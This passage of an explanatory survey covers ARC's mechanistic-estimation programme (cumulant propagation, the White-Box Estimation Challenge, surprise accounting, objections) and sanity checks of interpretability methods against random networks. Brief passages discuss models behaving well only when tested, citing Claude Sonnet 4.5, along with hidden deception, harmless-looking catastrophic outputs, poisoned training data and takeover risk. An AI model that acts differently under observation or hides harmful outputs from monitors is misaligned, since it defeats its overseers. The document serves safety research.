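- ε is the tolerance. A smaller ε means a more accurate estimate and a longer calculation.
- G is the estimator, an algorithm that takes in θ, π, c and ε and estimates the network's average output over x.

According to the principle, every type of network has an estimator G, and every set of weights has an explanation π, that together meet three requirements at any tolerance:

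1. G's running time is at most a constant multiple of (1/ε²) × the time it takes to run the network once.
2. On average over random contexts, (G's estimate − the true average)² ≤ ε² × the variance of the network's output.
3. G is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

The first two requirements describe how well sampling does. The variance measures how much the output varies across inputs, and the expected squared error from averaging N samples is the variance divided by N. Setting N to 1/ε² gives the right-hand side of the second requirement. If ε is 0.01, G can take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its error must be no larger than that from averaging 10,000 samples.

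The context c is meant to keep the explanation from simply containing the answer. If researchers had only one question, π could state the network's average output and G could copy it without analysing anything. But a context made of 40 yes-or-no entries allows about a trillion questions. An explanation as large as a network with a billion weights could not list all the answers, so it would have to describe something about the network that helps answer most of the questions.

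ARC asks only that estimates match sampling, because some facts about a network have no structure behind them. In one of its examples, a circuit has 100 yes-or-no inputs, but only the first ten affect its output. Those ten allow 1,024 combinations, and the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of them. The explanation should include the fact that only ten inputs matter, but there is no reason why the figure is 49% rather than 50%. An estimator with enough time can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer, whereas someone sampling at random would need about 10,000 samples to notice the difference from 50%. An estimator with time for only 512 combinations should treat the rest as evenly split, and it will then do only slightly better than sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, since they have much more structure, but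 this does not follow from the requirement to match sampling.

A good explanation also has to be findable. In a second version of the principle, one program trains the network while another uses the training process to build up π, taking at most about as long as the training. A model that came with its own explanation might then cost developers roughly twice as much. G would not check whether π was true. Under the principle, the estimates would be accurate on average over many possible training runs, which is a weaker guarantee than accuracy for the particular model that a company is about to release.

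### What "mechanistic" rules out

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that ARC's working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

Suppose a network has 20 yes-or-no inputs, giving 2²⁰ (about a million) possible combinations. A crude explanation suggests that the average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 combinations that an estimator tries. Sampling would put the average close to 1. A mechanistic estimator has to return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it has found 100 ones and has no structural basis for counting more.

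This answer would be absurd if the network always output 1. ARC responds that there would then be a short explanation of why it does, and the estimator could give the right answer once it had that explanation. ARC is so strict because it worries about models that behave well only when someone is likely to be checking. The tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier give reason for this worry, since the model's good results depended partly on its recognising that it was being tested.

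The rule also applies to parts of a network. If two neurons fire together on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator cannot take this as evidence that they usually do. The rule would exclude much of today's interpretability research, including descriptions of neurons based on passages that made them fire. A mechanistic estimator can still examine randomly chosen cases closely, as long as it does not treat them as representative of the others.

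### Cumulant propagation, layer by layer

The most developed method that meets this standard is cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) refined it for wide neural networks. The method passes a summary of how all the inputs vary through the network, instead of running individual inputs.

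The summary consists of statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order cumulants are variances and covariances; a covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Third-order and higher cumulants measure how a distribution differs from a normal distribution (the bell curve), for which they are all zero.

The calculation begins with the network's inputs. Wu and colleagues draw each input independently from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so all the other cumulants are 0. The algorithm then repeats two steps at each layer:

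1. It calculates the cumulants of every neuron's weighted sum. These follow exactly from the cumulants of the neuron's inputs. For instance, the average of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is w₁ times the average of x₁ plus w₂ times the average of x₂.
2. It estimates how the cumulants change when the neurons turn negative totals into zero. To do this, it replaces that rule with a polynomial that fits well where the totals usually fall, and it ignores most cumulants above a chosen order, K.

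After the last layer, the first-order cumulants are the estimates of the network's average outputs.

A tiny network shows where the errors come from. Two neurons in the first layer compute

a = max(0, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂) and b = max(0, 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂),

and a neuron in the second layer computes max(0, a − 0.5b). Both weighted sums in the first layer have an average of 0 and a variance of 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and their covariance is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Since they are exactly normal, a standard formula gives both a and b an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. It follows that a − 0.5b has an average of 0.199 and a variance of 0.341 + 0.5² × 0.341 = 0.426.

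If a − 0.5b were also normal, the average output would be 0.372, but the true value is 0.323. The estimate is too high because a and b cannot be negative, which makes the distribution of a − 0.5b lopsided. Including the third-order cumulant, which measures lopsidedness, lowers the estimate to 0.359, and including the fourth lowers it to 0.344. The method is much more accurate in wide networks, where each neuron sums hundreds of small contributions and the totals are much closer to normal.

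Higher-order cumulants take much more computation to track, because a layer of n neurons has about n² covariances, n³ third-order cumulants and so on. The most obvious version of the method also fails, because cumulants that include the same neuron more than once are much larger than those that link different neurons, so approximating them roughly ruins the estimate. Wu and colleagues handle the cumulants with repeated neurons separately. When they removed these adjustments, the error no longer shrank as the networks grew wider.

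### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the method on plain, untrained layered networks with random weights. Running one input through such a network takes time proportional to n², because each layer has n² weights, so sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². They proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to only n/ε², which is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n. The proof applies to networks of any fixed depth that use polynomials instead of the usual rule for negative totals. It covers only fairly precise estimates, with a squared error of at most about 1/n².

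Wu and colleagues also ran experiments, because a proof of this kind does not show how wide a network must be before the method does better. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the results depended heavily on depth.

| Hidden layers | Best versions of the method compared with sampling at the same cost |
|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | Squared error about 10 to 100 times lower |
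| 8 | Worse than sampling once the method includes fourth-order cumulants |

For some levels of accuracy with four hidden layers, the method needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did.

The method did especially well on rare events. To test this, Wu and colleagues changed the network's last step to output 1 if a total exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the small probability that the total exceeded 3. They gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, guessing zero is better than sampling for any probability below about 1 in 5,700. The method's typical error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, and it beat the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller. This result matters most for safety, because developers most need estimates of failures too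 rare to show up in tests.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that in practice the algorithms often run slower than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them for real hardware. Better engineering could probably fix this.

A much bigger limitation is that the networks are untrained. In a random network, most of the departure from a normal distribution is in the low-order cumulants that the method keeps. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method would ignore them. The Alignment Research Center compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the starting case, and the next step is to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. It expects that step to be much harder. Wu and colleagues did use their estimates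 to train a small network to imitate a random one, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

### A contest on deeper networks

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on the method. The challenge, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, began with random networks 256 neurons wide and 8 hidden layers deep. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but the organisers expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

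In the warm-up round, the leading entries appeared to build on ARC's third-order method. After the organisers increased the depth to 32 layers for Phase 1, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. A contestant's survey, *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), describes one team's improved cumulant method, which reduced the third-order method's squared error by 77% at 32 layers. Its error was still about eight times that of a method that ran a carefully spread-out set of inputs through the network.

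For Phase 2, which closed to entries on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep so that cumulant methods would be more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on depth divided by width. That ratio was 1/8 in Phase 1 but only 1/64 in Phase 2, the same as in the four-layer networks where their method had done well. A Phase 2 win for cumulant methods would therefore not show that they work under Phase 1 conditions. But large language models are also very wide for their depth, so depth may be less of an obstacle for them than the effects of training.

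### Proofs and best guesses

A stricter way to do without human readers would be to ask for a proof, which a computer can check line by line. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find one version of this, compact proofs, promising. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses work on compact proofs by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues. They trained a small transformer to find the largest of several numbers, then constructed several proofs of lower bounds on its accuracy.

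The longest proof checked every possible input and gave the strongest guarantee, while the shortest established only that the network was at least 0% accurate, which is true of any network. Between these extremes, a proof that used more of the network's structure could guarantee higher accuracy at the same length. Researchers can therefore measure how well they understand a network without asking whether an explanation feels satisfying.

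ARC nevertheless doubts that proofs will work for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network could affect one another, including incidental ones, and assume the worst about each. These worst-case assumptions add up and weaken the guarantee. In Gross and colleagues' work, the shorter proofs gave much lower guarantees even for a small network.

The alternative, which ARC calls a heuristic explanation, is to treat parts of a network as unrelated unless someone has identified a relationship between them, and then make a best guess. For example, one can treat the decimal digits of π as random and estimate that a tenth of them are zeros, without proving anything about π. If someone later found a pattern in the digits, the estimate would change. ARC produced a heuristic explanation for the transformer that Gross and colleagues had studied. ARC estimated the errors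 that Gross and colleagues had assumed to be as bad as possible, and the result was much closer to the network's true accuracy than their guarantees were.

ARC now usually calls such a prediction a mechanistic estimate. Unlike the conclusion of a valid proof, it can be wrong. Someone who overlooks a relationship, such as a trigger that causes all three conditions for a catastrophe, will get a confident estimate that is far too low. A valid proof could give only a weak guarantee in that case, but the guarantee would still be true.

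### Measuring what remains unexplained

If nobody is going to read an explanation, researchers need another way to tell whether it is complete. ARC's method is surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. Correctly guessing the result of one fair coin toss is worth one bit, and correctly guessing ten is worth ten. The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

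The first term counts how many things the explanation must assume, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems. This score is close to the one Ayonrinde and Jaburi use to judge explanations, but with the sign reversed so that lower is better.

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the formula with a circuit that has eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit uses AND, OR and NOT gates and outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. The table shows what happens as someone notices more of its structure.

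| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

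The last row fully explains the behaviour. The two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers, so one of them must be true, and an OR gate outputs "true" whenever either input is true. The pattern of NOT gates seems almost worthless until someone notices that of the AND and OR gates, so a search that stopped when gains were small could miss the real explanation.

ARC considers a behaviour fully understood when the total surprise, in bits, is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that produced the behaviour. By this standard, a list of facts is a good enough explanation of a network that has only memorised them, as long as no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

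### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has applied these standards to some very small networks. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on a group that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks take in one number at a time and update a few neurons after each.

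| Weights | Numbers in the list | Performance | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 lists | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% correct | More or less fully understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% correct | Not fully understood |

For the smallest of the three networks, researchers divided the possible inputs into regions where the network follows a simple formula, then checked the formula in each region. This predicted the error rate almost exactly with a few calculations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The total surprise was about 40 bits, which is plausibly the amount of optimisation that went into training. But the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so this method quickly becomes impractical. For the network with 32 weights, researchers had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and their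 method was about as efficient as sampling.

The network with 432 weights has 16 neurons, and researchers worked out what some of them do. One neuron approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. The researchers used this idea to design their own 22-neuron network, which was 99% accurate. But they could explain only five of the trained network's neurons in this way, because most of the others have many more connections and the small errors in their descriptions added up. They could not predict how often the trained network would be right.

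This result shows that researchers can describe several neurons clearly and largely correctly without being able to predict a network's accuracy, which supports the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) doubts about readable explanations. But ARC's own methods have not solved the problem either. ARC has issued an open challenge to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and it would regard success on most of the larger networks in the collection as a major breakthrough. Size alone is not the difficulty, since Wu and colleagues could beat sampling on random networks with hundreds of thousands of weights.

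In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, ARC acknowledged that it cannot yet achieve the exhaustive understanding it wants "even for the simplest networks". It presumably means understanding by a general method, since researchers analysed the network with ten weights by hand. ARC also doubts that other approaches to mechanistic interpretability can explain these networks.

### Objections to the programme

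David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, came to doubt that anyone could find the explanations ARC needs. Mathematicians have long used informal arguments like the one about the digits of π, but nobody has created a formal language for them. The search for explanations could also work on the wrong problem. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A program searching for the best explanation of these facts might only rediscover gravity and never reach the part of the network that matters for safety.

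The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since changed its plans in a way that partly answers this. It now wants π to capture all the structure that the network has learned, and no longer wants to choose which behaviours deserve an explanation. The estimator should work through the remaining detail as it gets more computing time. This makes the target of the search clearer but more ambitious. ARC admits that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

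Matolcsi's other main worry was about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of a fact about the world that it learned from its training text. An explanation of the model has to take such facts as given. But if the explanation can also take as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it will miss the kind of deception that ARC wants to detect.

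ARC's answer is for researchers to learn about the world from samples, then deduce how the model will behave in such a world. They can learn about the world this way because training has not shaped it to look good to people, as it may have shaped the model. In the simplest case, they might know that an input follows a normal distribution with a known variance but an unknown average. They would estimate the average from data and calculate the model's expected output from that estimate, which can be more accurate than running the model on the same data.

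Christiano has also replied to Matolcsi that an explanation should rely on the simplest possible facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, whereas the claim that a model behaves well in every situation is about as complicated as the model itself. This is a sensible way to decide which facts an explanation may rely on, but ARC has done little work on it so far. The assumption that the world is not set up to deceive is also doubtful when attackers can plant misleading examples in the training data.

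A different objection comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond its output for each input. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, no practical analysis of the finished weights could reveal a hidden danger. ARC accepts this and proposes to watch the network throughout training, recording each piece of structure as it appears. That may work for a company that trains its own model, but it would not help an auditor who receives only the finished weights, or a company that builds on a model someone else trained.

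The plan also has a gap when the model is more capable than the program that labels its outputs. The model might produce a catastrophic output that looks harmless. The program would not label it 1, so even a perfect estimate of how often the program outputs 1 would miss it. ARC hopes to close this gap with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would explain why a model's outputs normally look good and raise an alarm when one looks good for some other reason. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and it is mostly on hold while ARC works on explaining why models perform well.

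### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, meaning that someone who understood the explanation could predict the result without running the program. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always managed to explain surprising results eventually. If billiard balls in a simulation keep gathering on one side of the table, for instance, people expect to find a reason.

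The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians have discovered and explained many surprising patterns by hand. Training now finds far more complicated behaviour automatically, so perhaps a similar process could find the explanations. Christiano thinks this is less than 50% likely. The history of mathematics is encouraging but limited evidence, since people may have been more likely to notice and study patterns they could explain.

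Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems can do the work better than its researchers. Matolcsi puts the chance at roughly zero. Christiano still thinks the attempt is worthwhile as a backup in case existing safety methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which Christiano considers 20–30% likely. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the programme is going to fail, Christiano sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

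## Would the same explanation appear for a network that learned nothing?

ARC's methods may take years to work on trained networks, if they ever do. Until then, researchers will mostly rely on explanations that people can read, and they need ways to catch the false ones. One of the simplest is to apply the same explanation method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the method explains that network as convincingly as it explains a trained one, a convincing explanation is no evidence of what the trained network learned.

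The logic is the same as for a medical test. Bayes' rule gives

odds after seeing the explanation = odds before × (chance of such an explanation if the network learned the skill ÷ chance of it if the network learned nothing).

Suppose a method gives a convincing account of how a network recognises irony for 90% of the networks that can do so. If it also gives one for 10% of random networks, a convincing account multiplies the odds that the network can recognise irony by nine. If it gives one for 90% of random networks, a convincing account doesn't change those odds.

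### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Brain researchers learned this lesson from *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). The team put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They divided the scan into small blocks called voxels and tested whether each one was more active during the photographs than during rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed a threshold that random noise should pass only once in 1,000 tests. Several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

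With 8,064 tests, about eight voxels should pass by chance, and these tend to clump together because neighbouring voxels have similar readings. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed. All the major software packages already offered such corrections, but in a longer article with the same title, they reported that only 74% of the relevant studies published in the journal NeuroImage in 2008 had used one.

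Méloux and colleagues apply the comparison to AI, using "dead salmon" to mean a case in which researchers fully analyse a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. In their simplest example, they gave the language model BERT random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. The correction that removed the salmon result also removes these correlations. It does not help when a result is far better than chance but no better than the result for a random network, as happens with several popular methods.

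### Heat maps that ignored the weights

The best-known early test was of heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) start from a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its sensitivity to each input is that input's weight, so an explanation based on sensitivity has to change when the weights do. They randomised the weights of image networks, either one layer at a time or in more and more layers until no training was left, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels.

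Two of the methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed the test. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of such methods, their maps did not depend on the network's weights or training data. The outline of a bird in one of these maps would therefore appear even if the network had learned nothing, so it is not evidence that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

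Later studies narrowed this verdict. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tested eight methods and found that all those that use a network's unmodified sensitivities do respond to random weights, though the result also depends on how researchers randomise the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the choice of images matters too. Because nobody knows what the correct map looks like for an ordinary photograph, the researchers made images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to identify only one of them. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for a random network looked clearly different. The method therefore passes the test for images of that kind, but the maps that failed the original test would still have looked much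 the same whatever the network had learned.

### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders. They took language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and compared each trained model with several random versions. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number of about the right size. In another, they kept the trained lists of numbers that represent each word and randomised everything else. They also used each model as it was before training.

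They trained sparse autoencoders on every version and sampled 100 features from each. A language model read passages that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. It then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages were the ones that activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The method can produce low scores, since they fell almost to 0.5 when Heap and colleagues fed the trained model random noise instead of words. Among the smallest models, random versions scored noticeably worse than trained ones. The problem therefore appears to be greatest for large models, which are the ones people most want to explain.

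In another version of the test, researchers keep the trained network and randomise part of the tool used to explain it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models while holding some of the autoencoders' weights at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones on the field's standard metrics.

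| What the score measures | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well the features rebuild the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few features detect a given concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely changing features edits the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random autoencoders still learned something, because training could adjust their other weights. But if such different dictionaries get nearly the same scores, the scores cannot show that either one contains the network's real features.

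Korznikov and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four leading autoencoder designs rebuilt the data fairly well, accounting for about 71% of the variation. One recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common. An autoencoder could therefore rebuild the data fairly well while missing almost every rare feature.

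### What random networks contain

Unlike the dead salmon, which was not processing the photographs, a random network does process its input, and that input is real language. Random layers scramble the input without destroying its structure. If an untrained network receives the word "lion", some pattern in its activations will usually still reveal this several layers later. Heap and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders may be describing this simple structure faithfully.

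Their other results support this. In random networks, features tended to respond to only one or a few words, regardless of layer. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as expected if they represented more abstract concepts. The description "the word *lion*" can be accurate and score highly even if the network has learned nothing about lions.

Méloux and colleagues measured how much training adds by fitting simple classifiers, called probes, to the activations of a trained model and of 100 random versions of it.

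| What the probe had to predict | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review was positive | BERT | Every layer beat guessing, but none clearly beat the random versions |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers beat the random versions |
| The location of a named place | Pythia, 160 million weights | The final layers beat the random versions |

In the third experiment, the random versions kept the trained numerical representation of each word. Those representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' locations, and about 38% was still recoverable after the random layers. A researcher who compared the trained model only with guessing would have credited its later layers with geography that the word representations already contained.

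Random networks have real structure, so many individual descriptions that also fit a random network are not made up. To show that training produced what they describe, researchers still have to subtract what a random network already provides.

A failed control sometimes discredits the score more than the explanations. When Heap and colleagues measured the variety of words that activated each feature, they could see a difference between single-word features and abstract ones that the average description score had hidden. Some features from trained networks may therefore be just what their descriptions suggest, but researchers will need better evidence than the score, because features from random networks can score just as highly.

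### One neuron with three labels

Misleading explanations also arise in trained networks. Hendrycks and Hiscott, arguing against mechanistic interpretability, cite a study of a BERT neuron from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to ones about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most strongly to ones that began with a date and described historical events, and among sentences from novels, to ones about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

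To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked pairs of annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron. Others contained those that most strongly activated a random direction, and the rest contained sentences picked at random. The annotators did not know whether a set was random.

| Type of set | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
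|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were mostly real, since annotators rarely saw any in random sentences. But arbitrary combinations of neurons produced them as often as single neurons did. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the same direction picks out a different group of similar sentences in each collection. The annotators would have been wrong only if they had assumed that the pattern was the neuron's function.

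The study shows why researchers need to test a label on several kinds of text, and why Goodfire's researchers compared their neurons with random directions. It covers only a few neurons in one old model, so it does not establish how many of today's labels are wrong.

### Many circuits for one small network

Several incompatible explanations may fit a network even when it has learned something real, which can lead to what McCormick calls narrative collapse. An explanation is identifiable when the evidence rules out its rivals. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, which predates the dead-salmon paper, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability are strict enough to make explanations identifiable.

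They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second" and output 1 if either is true.

| Inputs | At least one | Both | Output by the first method | Only the first | Only the second | Output by the second method |
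|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods produce identical outputs through different steps, so one might expect looking inside the network to reveal which method it uses.

The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so Méloux and colleagues could check every possible circuit. They deleted parts of the network in every combination and ran what remained as a separate network. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logical steps that matched the activations of each circuit's neurons, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

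More than one interpretation can fit all of a neuron's activations. Suppose a neuron has two inputs and outputs the number of them that are 1. If a researcher counts any output above 0.5 as "on", the neuron detects whether at least one input is 1, but with a cut-off of 1.5 it detects whether both are.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate methods of computing XOR and searching for neurons that might carry out their steps. This time they tested each match with interventions. Changing the neurons had to affect the output in exactly the same way as changing the corresponding step. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each method.

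The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers did not count the largest circuits. No network had just one interpretation, and preferring the simplest did not narrow the choice to one.

XOR is unusually easy to explain in many different ways because it has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, although the decline was no longer clear beyond four functions. A language model has to handle vastly more inputs, which may rule out many more rival explanations. But a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can list all the circuits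 in a large language model, so the number of rivals to a published circuit is unknown.

### When rival explanations matter

Having several explanations is not always a problem. Physicists can use whichever of two formulations of classical mechanics is more convenient, because the two describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Rival circuits are more of a problem when they imply different outcomes for the same change to the network.

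Méloux and colleagues give an example in the dead-salmon paper. Two neurons, A and B, copy the same input, which is either 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit containing only A, only B, or both always gives the right output. The circuit with both is the correct description, but a preference for small circuits rules it out and gives no reason to choose between the other two. An engineer who believed the A-only explanation might delete A to stop the behaviour, and would find that nothing had changed. Researchers have seen a similar effect in real networks, where other components compensate for a deleted one.

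An intervention resolves this case. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1. The B-only explanation predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out the A-only explanation in the same way. Testing more interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that predict every result correctly. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions to test, because a backup route may become active only in certain contexts.

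### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights generated from a number called a seed, so researchers can train two autoencoders that differ only in their seeds. If a network had one true set of features and autoencoders reliably found it, both would contain the same features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired up the features of two such autoencoders and measured how closely each pair's directions agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They counted a feature as shared if both the pattern that detects it and the pattern it adds back to the activations scored at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared with dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, and 42% with smaller dictionaries for a small Pythia model. Many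 unshared features had good descriptions, so someone who trained a single autoencoder would have missed interpretable features without knowing it.

In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and only about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. These results are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a looser definition of a match and smaller dictionaries, which Paulo and Belrose had found overlap more.

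Removing the features that reappeared damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features, which tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words. More training reduced the share of unstable features to about 8%, where it levelled off.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different seeds cover much the same region of the activations, so even these features were not just noise. Similarly, two surveyors could describe the same flat field using different pairs of arrows, one pointing north and east and the other north-east and north-west. Both pairs cover the field, though none of the arrows match. The researchers reproduced the result with artificial data in which some of the true features lay in a shared plane. The autoencoders found the plane but could not reliably pick out the true features within it. In such cases, researchers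 can trust the region more than the label on any single feature.

When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic descriptions could still score highly. The drop in stability is good evidence that autoencoders pick up something the network learned in training, even though the usual description score cannot distinguish a trained network from a random one. Stability does not prove that a feature is real, however, since a method that gave every neuron the same label would be perfectly stable.

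### Treating an explanation as an estimate

Méloux and colleagues propose in the dead-salmon paper that researchers treat explanations as statistical estimates, like the measured effect of a drug in a clinical trial. Researchers would begin by stating which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its mistakes. They might ask what happens to the output when they change each activation, for example, and allow only circuits with at most ten components. The best explanation is then the one with the lowest

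average error = average gap between the network's answer and the explanation's answer, over all the chosen questions.

If even the lowest error is large, no explanation of the permitted form is good enough. If several explanations tie, researchers should report all of them. They should also repeat the analysis with different data, seeds and settings to see how much the explanation changes, as a drug trial reports a range around its estimate. Finally, they should compare it with random networks by calculating

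p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks tested).

If a researcher tests 20 random networks and all of them score worse than the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below 0.05, a common threshold for statistical significance. Some other controls take even less work, such as shuffling the labels that a probe has to predict.

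These habits would catch many lucky findings, but when several explanations fit the evidence equally well, they would only reveal this, not show which one is right. Researchers could also choose questions that favour the explanation they like, although they would at least have to disclose the choice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory virtues can rule out some explanations, but they cannot decide between candidates like neurons A and B, which are exact mirror images.

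The proposal also makes explanations harder to read. Méloux and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting parts. An honest report on a large network could easily have more parts than that, even without the rival explanations.

### Interventions need controls too

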